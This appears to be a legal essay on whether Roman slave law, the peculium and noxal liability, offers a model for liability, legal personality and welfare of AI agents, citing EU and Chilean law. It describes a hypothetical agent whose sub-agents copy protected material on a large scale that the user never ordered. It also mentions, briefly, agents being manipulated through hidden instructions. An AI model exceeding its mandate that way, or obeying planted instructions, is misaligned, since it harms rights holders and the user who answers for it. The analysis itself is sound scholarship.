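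Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics and regulation of AI, objects to the whole approach. In a May 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she writes that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "just a vector of power for capital". In 2017, Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in *Of, For, and By the People* that legal fictions of personhood had led to abuse before, and that electronic persons would be hard to hold accountable for violating other people's rights. Avila Negri fears that electronic personality would hide the people really responsible and pass their risks on to anyone who shares a space with the robots. He does not expect courts to solve this by disregarding the separate legal personality, as they sometimes do with companies.

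These objections are to legal personality, but in the furniture maker's case a capped fund protects the owner as well as personality would. Anyone who accepts the objections should therefore be wary of a digital peculium too, unless rules remove the cap.

The Roman rule on orders is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own steps. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user did not order the copying. In Roman terms, the request resembles appointing a manager more than ordering a particular deal, but the rule on managers concerned contracts, so it would not settle the copyright claim. Mukherjee and Chang would give the agent neither a fund of its own nor legal personality. They would use evidence of its goals, predictions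 and safeguards to trace blame to the people who built and used it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has not adopted electronic personality. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider it as a long-term option for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. Parliament also recommended a register, insurance and compensation funds. Avila Negri notes that the Commission left electronic personality out of the AI regulation it proposed in April 2021. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny legal personhood to AI.

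Katherine González Navarro tests the Parliament's proposal against Chilean law in a chapter of *V Jornadas de Profesoras de derecho privado*, edited by Rodríguez Alfaro, Illanes Valdés and Montecinos Tota (2025). Under Article 545 of the Civil Code, a legal person can exercise rights and take on obligations. As she reads the proposal, an electronic person would have only obligations. It would own nothing for creditors to seize, so holding it liable would be pointless, although she allows that rights in its own creations might one day give it some assets. She concludes that the real motive was to exempt manufacturers from liability. Her point about assets does not count against Amunátegui, who wants the special status so that there is a patrimony to pay from.

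EU law already makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly includes software and AI systems. As adopted, it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Ramos-Zaga doubts that an agent is defective merely because outsiders can manipulate it with hidden instructions, since all current language models share that weakness. The haulier would have to rely on national law in any case, because only natural persons can claim under the new directive and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

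Unlike some other countries, Chile has no special regime for damage caused by AI, as Torres Mac-Pherson, Salgado Alonso and Villarroel Contreras (2025) observe in *Responsabilidad civil por daños provenientes de ilícitos*. Its AI bill, modelled on the EU's AI Act, was still before the Senate in early December 2026. For now, a Chilean haulier in the same position would have to sue the furniture maker or the software supplier under the ordinary rules of civil liability.

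## Objections to using slavery as the model

The Roman rules on slaves' debts and wrongs existed so that people could profit from owning other people. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, writes that most Roman slaves suffered inhuman treatment, including torture and sexual exploitation. Some critics think this history makes slave law a poor guide to AI. Others argue that machines are too unlike slaves to be compared with them, or that company law already offers what is useful in the Roman rules.

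### Borrowing from slave law

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) notes that Katz and Pagallo draw on "the darker history of slavery" when they compare AI systems with slaves who had a peculium. He says legislators could create something similar today, but that long-discarded slave laws are "not the strongest case" for doing so. He also warns against comparing the recognition of machines with the freeing of slaves, because equating AI with oppressed people risks trivialising what those people achieved. He discusses the analogy in general and does not mention Amunátegui Perelló.

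In "Why Robots Should not Be Slaves", a chapter of his 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot*, the philosopher David Gunkel is surprised by how many serious writers have proposed what he calls "Slavery 2.0", a status for robots somewhere between person and thing. He objects to these proposals as a group because he thinks such a status would cause more and worse problems than it solved.

Deibel replies that lawyers can study a legal technique without approving of the institution it served. She calls slavery immoral, in Rome and now, and says she is not arguing for reviving Roman institutions. She is interested in how the jurists reasoned when they set aside the boundary between persons and things for economic reasons.

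Her distinction works better for some rules than for others. The limit on what creditors can claim from an owner does not depend on slavery, since the praetor also applied it to fathers whose free sons did business. A lawyer who objected to citing slavery could cite the sons instead, although a son also owed the whole debt himself, which an artificial agent cannot. Noxal surrender is harder to separate from slavery, because the master handed over a human being instead of paying damages.

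Amunátegui Perelló relies on slave law less than the objection assumes. He bases his argument about who owns an agent's output on the Chilean Civil Code and mentions slaves only in a footnote, and his newspaper column does not mention them. He could drop the comparison with slaves and lose little more than a fallback argument. Chesterman's worry that the comparison trivialises slavery is harder to answer, because it applies whatever rules a lawyer takes from the comparison.

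### A slave's will and a machine's

A Roman slave could make promises and understand orders, and the jurists relied on this. Deibel explains that a freed slave who paid a debt from his time in slavery could not demand the money back, because his promise had created a natural obligation. She also notes that slaves, unlike young children, were legally responsible for their wrongs because they could tell right from wrong.

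Ulpian excuses slaves who obey their masters, unless the act is an atrocious crime (Digest 50.17.157, quoted in *Los fundamentos históricos del sistema jurídico versus la personalidad electrónica* by Rojo Gallego-Burín, 2020). He evidently expected a slave to recognise such a crime and refuse. Developers can train an AI agent to refuse some requests, but if it complies with one it should have refused, a court can blame only the people who built or used it.

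Slaves also had a motive to do well. Deibel cites an estimate that masters in the early Empire freed one slave in ten every five years, and some economists explain this as a reward for productive work. A slave who ran a cloth business might hope that good results would help him gain freedom. The furniture maker's purchasing agent has no such prospect. Its fund of 10,000 euros may make the firm more careful, but there is no reason to think it does the same for the agent.

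In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) describe a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered rewards to Anthropic's model Claude and gave money to a charity it had "chosen". Alexander et al. think such incentives may already be useful for safety, and would work better if the system could hold assets. But a model might respond to an offer of money only because people do in its training texts, so the pilot is weak evidence that a fund would motivate an AI agent the way the hope of freedom could motivate a slave.

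Gemelli (2023), in *Il robot come servus novus*, accepts much of this contrast but still recommends a digital peculium. He says slaves were risky for their masters because they had free will and could make disastrous decisions that the master could not control. On the traditional view he describes, a machine can act on command but cannot will anything. His position is consistent, because an owner who cannot predict an agent's purchases faces much the same financial risk whether or not the agent has a will.

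For contracts, this is the best reply to the objection. Claims against a Roman master depended mainly on his own part in the business, and a court could examine the part of an AI agent's owner in the same way. An AI agent does not consent to the contract as a slave did, but legislators can supply a substitute. Chesterman points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in the United States already validates contracts made through electronic agents without treating the agents as persons.

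The reply is weaker in cases of damage, because noxal liability depended on the slave's own fault. Legislators would need another test, such as whether the product was defective or its owner was careless, and Roman slave law is little help in choosing one.

### Suffering and fundamental rights

In his column, Amunátegui himself describes algorithms as entities without will or subjectivity. He says beings are usually given protection equivalent to human rights because they can experience the world and suffer. Since an algorithm does not suffer, he argues, it should not have fundamental rights. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within hours it was praising Hitler and making sexual propositions to users, and Microsoft took it offline. He says people would have had to put up with such outbursts from a human being.

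If Amunátegui is right about suffering, part of the moral objection fails, since Microsoft enslaved nobody by owning Tay and wronged nobody by switching it off. But the same lack of inner life that would make an agent harmless to own would also make it less like a slave, who differed from an ox because he could understand a bargain, commit a crime or hope for freedom. The two would still be alike in function, since both are property that can negotiate and can leave an owner with a debt he did not expect.

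Amunátegui thinks artificial consciousness is improbable because nobody knows what consciousness is. He calls it "magical thinking" to expect a neural network to begin to experience the world once it has enough connections. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on size alone, but his main argument does not follow. Conscious animals evolved without anyone understanding consciousness, and engineers might conceivably produce a conscious machine by accident. He also remarks that trees apparently have some form of consciousness without neural networks. If they do, consciousness does not require a brain, which makes a conscious machine easier to imagine.

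Later research does not settle the question, but it gives less support to the word "improbable". Alexander and colleagues cite studies by Patrick Butlin and others (2023) and Robert Long and others (2024) for the view that some AI systems, even current ones, may have mental states and possibly suffer. Butlin's group was more cautious, concluding that no system of its day was conscious, but it saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. Chesterman (2026) says that no system yet shows evidence of consciousness, and adds that people do not understand consciousness even in themselves. Amunátegui can therefore say that nobody has shown an algorithm to be conscious, but he has not shown that a conscious one is unlikely.

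If he is wrong and the furniture maker's agent can suffer, he would lose his reason for denying it fundamental rights. He would not have to grant them, though, because he treats suffering as necessary for such rights but does not say it is enough. People own animals, and the law protects animals from cruelty without making them persons. Alexander and colleagues think legislators could protect the welfare of current AI systems in the same way. The firm would then still own the agent and be liable for its debts, but might no longer be free to delete it or hand it over to the haulier.

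Welfare rules would be a poor answer if the agent's mental life resembled a human's. Rome had such rules. According to Deibel, Nero let slaves complain about their masters in court, and Antoninus Pius treated a master who killed a slave as guilty of homicide, but the slaves remained property. A firm that owned a humanlike agent on those terms would be keeping a slave in the ordinary sense, and the moral objection would apply in full.

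Deibel suggests that if an AI system ever gained legal capacity, it might resemble a Roman freedman, a freed slave who became a citizen but still owed services to his former master. The operator or manufacturer would take the master's place. If the system had humanlike interests, this arrangement would only partly free it.

The company-like status in Amunátegui's column would not be enough either. Alexander and colleagues point out that a court can dissolve a company and legislators can take away its rights, whereas freedom from slavery should not depend on what is useful to others. His stable patrimony could still pay the agent's creditors, but it would not protect the agent from its owner.

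### Companies instead of slaves

Pagallo described the peculium as a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman quotes the phrase and says that nothing prevents legislators from creating such structures today. He would first make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm. If that were not enough, companies could be set up for AI systems, provided any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules that already apply to other companies. Those rules let courts disregard a company that its owners use for fraud.

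The furniture maker could already form a subsidiary with 10,000 euros of capital to run the purchasing agent, without giving the agent a new status. The storage company and the haulier would share the same 10,000 euros as they would under a fund open to both. They would also have the protection that company law already gives creditors against shareholders.

The objection only slightly weakens Amunátegui's column, since he suggests a company-like status himself. It is more serious for people who want a digital peculium, because they need to explain what the new fund would do that a subsidiary could not. They could answer that forming a company for each agent would cost too much when a firm may start hundreds in a day, although one subsidiary could run them all.

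A better answer is that Roman law made exceptions to limited liability. For example, a master was fully liable for a purchase he had ordered. Company law ordinarily has no equivalent exceptions, so legislators who wanted them would have to add them or write them into the rules for a new fund.

Even supporters of a digital peculium would not use it for every robot. Gemelli thinks an insured fund would suit robots that businesses use, but not those that care for people at home. For care robots he would cap the damages a user can owe, following the *taxatio*, a Roman clause that limited what a judge could award when the sum was uncertain. The law can therefore limit an owner's liability without a company or a fund.

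Rojo Gallego-Burín argues that electronic personality cannot be modelled on that of companies, because behind every company there are people who have joined together for a common purpose, and this is never true of a robot. She says that giving a robot personality serves no purpose if there is a person behind it. If there is nobody, the law would have to treat the robot as fully autonomous, which she considers impossible because a robot always depends on a human.

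She published this in October 2020, a month after Amunátegui's column, and does not cite him. Although she rejects electronic personality, she agrees with him that robots are like Roman slaves in being subject to an owner's power. She asks why owners should not pay for the damage their robots cause, as masters did under the noxal rules. She disagrees with him about companies, and does not argue that company law is enough.

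Her argument would also rule out some ordinary companies. A company with a single shareholder has only one person behind it, but its separate personality is still useful because it protects the rest of that person's property. The same would be true of an electronic person. Whether owners of AI agents should have that protection is a separate question, and creditors have good reason to object to it.

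### Between person and thing

Alexander and colleagues, two lawyers and a philosopher, object to any status halfway between person and thing, not to Amunátegui Perelló's version of the comparison with slavery in particular. They judge legal categories by whether the rules as a whole make sense, without being contradictory or arbitrary. Slaves were persons in some respects and objects in others. Alexander and colleagues think this confused the law in both Rome and the United States, and they expect hybrid categories for AI to fail in the same way. On their view, legislators would have to choose between treating a system as an object, creating a company-like person connected with it, or recognising the system itself as a person with basic rights.

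Their Roman evidence is thin. They take it from a nineteenth-century textbook and from Deibel, who comes close to the opposite conclusion. She thinks the jurists built a coherent system by treating slaves as persons for some purposes and things for others. The praetors introduced the business claims in the late Republic, and Justinian's Digest still included them in 533. Rules that lasted more than five hundred years were not obviously unstable, though they may have been unjust.

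The American evidence is stronger. Politicians disagreed over whether to count slaves when allotting seats in Congress, and courts had to decide what happened to slaves who reached free territory. In *Dred Scott*, the Supreme Court held that even freed slaves were not citizens, although many had been voting in free states for years. Alexander and colleagues say the decision arguably contributed to the Civil War. But an AI purchasing agent with a fund for packaging doesn't raise the problems of that case, in which a man sued for his freedom while the states disagreed about whether slavery should exist at all.

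Companion robots are a harder case. Alexander and colleagues point out that if a state let people marry robots but still classed robots as objects, the robot could not validly consent to the marriage and would have no legal right to take the couple's adopted child on a trip. Another country might refuse to recognise the marriage.

They also mention people who want to leave a robot an inheritance, a case Roman law does address. Suppose a widow leases a companion robot and leaves it her house. If a court applied Gaius's rule on legacies left to a slave held in usufruct, the house would go to the leasing company, as the robot's owner. That result is coherent, but it is almost certainly not what she wanted. Labeo would have asked for whose sake she made the gift, which doesn't help here because she made it for the robot's sake.

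Objections of this kind affect Deibel more than Amunátegui. Deibel expects AI to be both a person and a thing. Amunátegui classes agents as things, and giving them a fund that belongs to their owner would not change that. Alexander and colleagues themselves consider object status adequate for the systems of 2025.

The company-like status in his column comes closer to the line they draw. They argue that a company formed around an AI system would be separate from the system, which would remain an object with no right to control the company. This separation does not matter for Amunátegui's purpose, which is to create a patrimony that creditors can collect from. It would be a serious defect if he aimed to give the system rights of its own.
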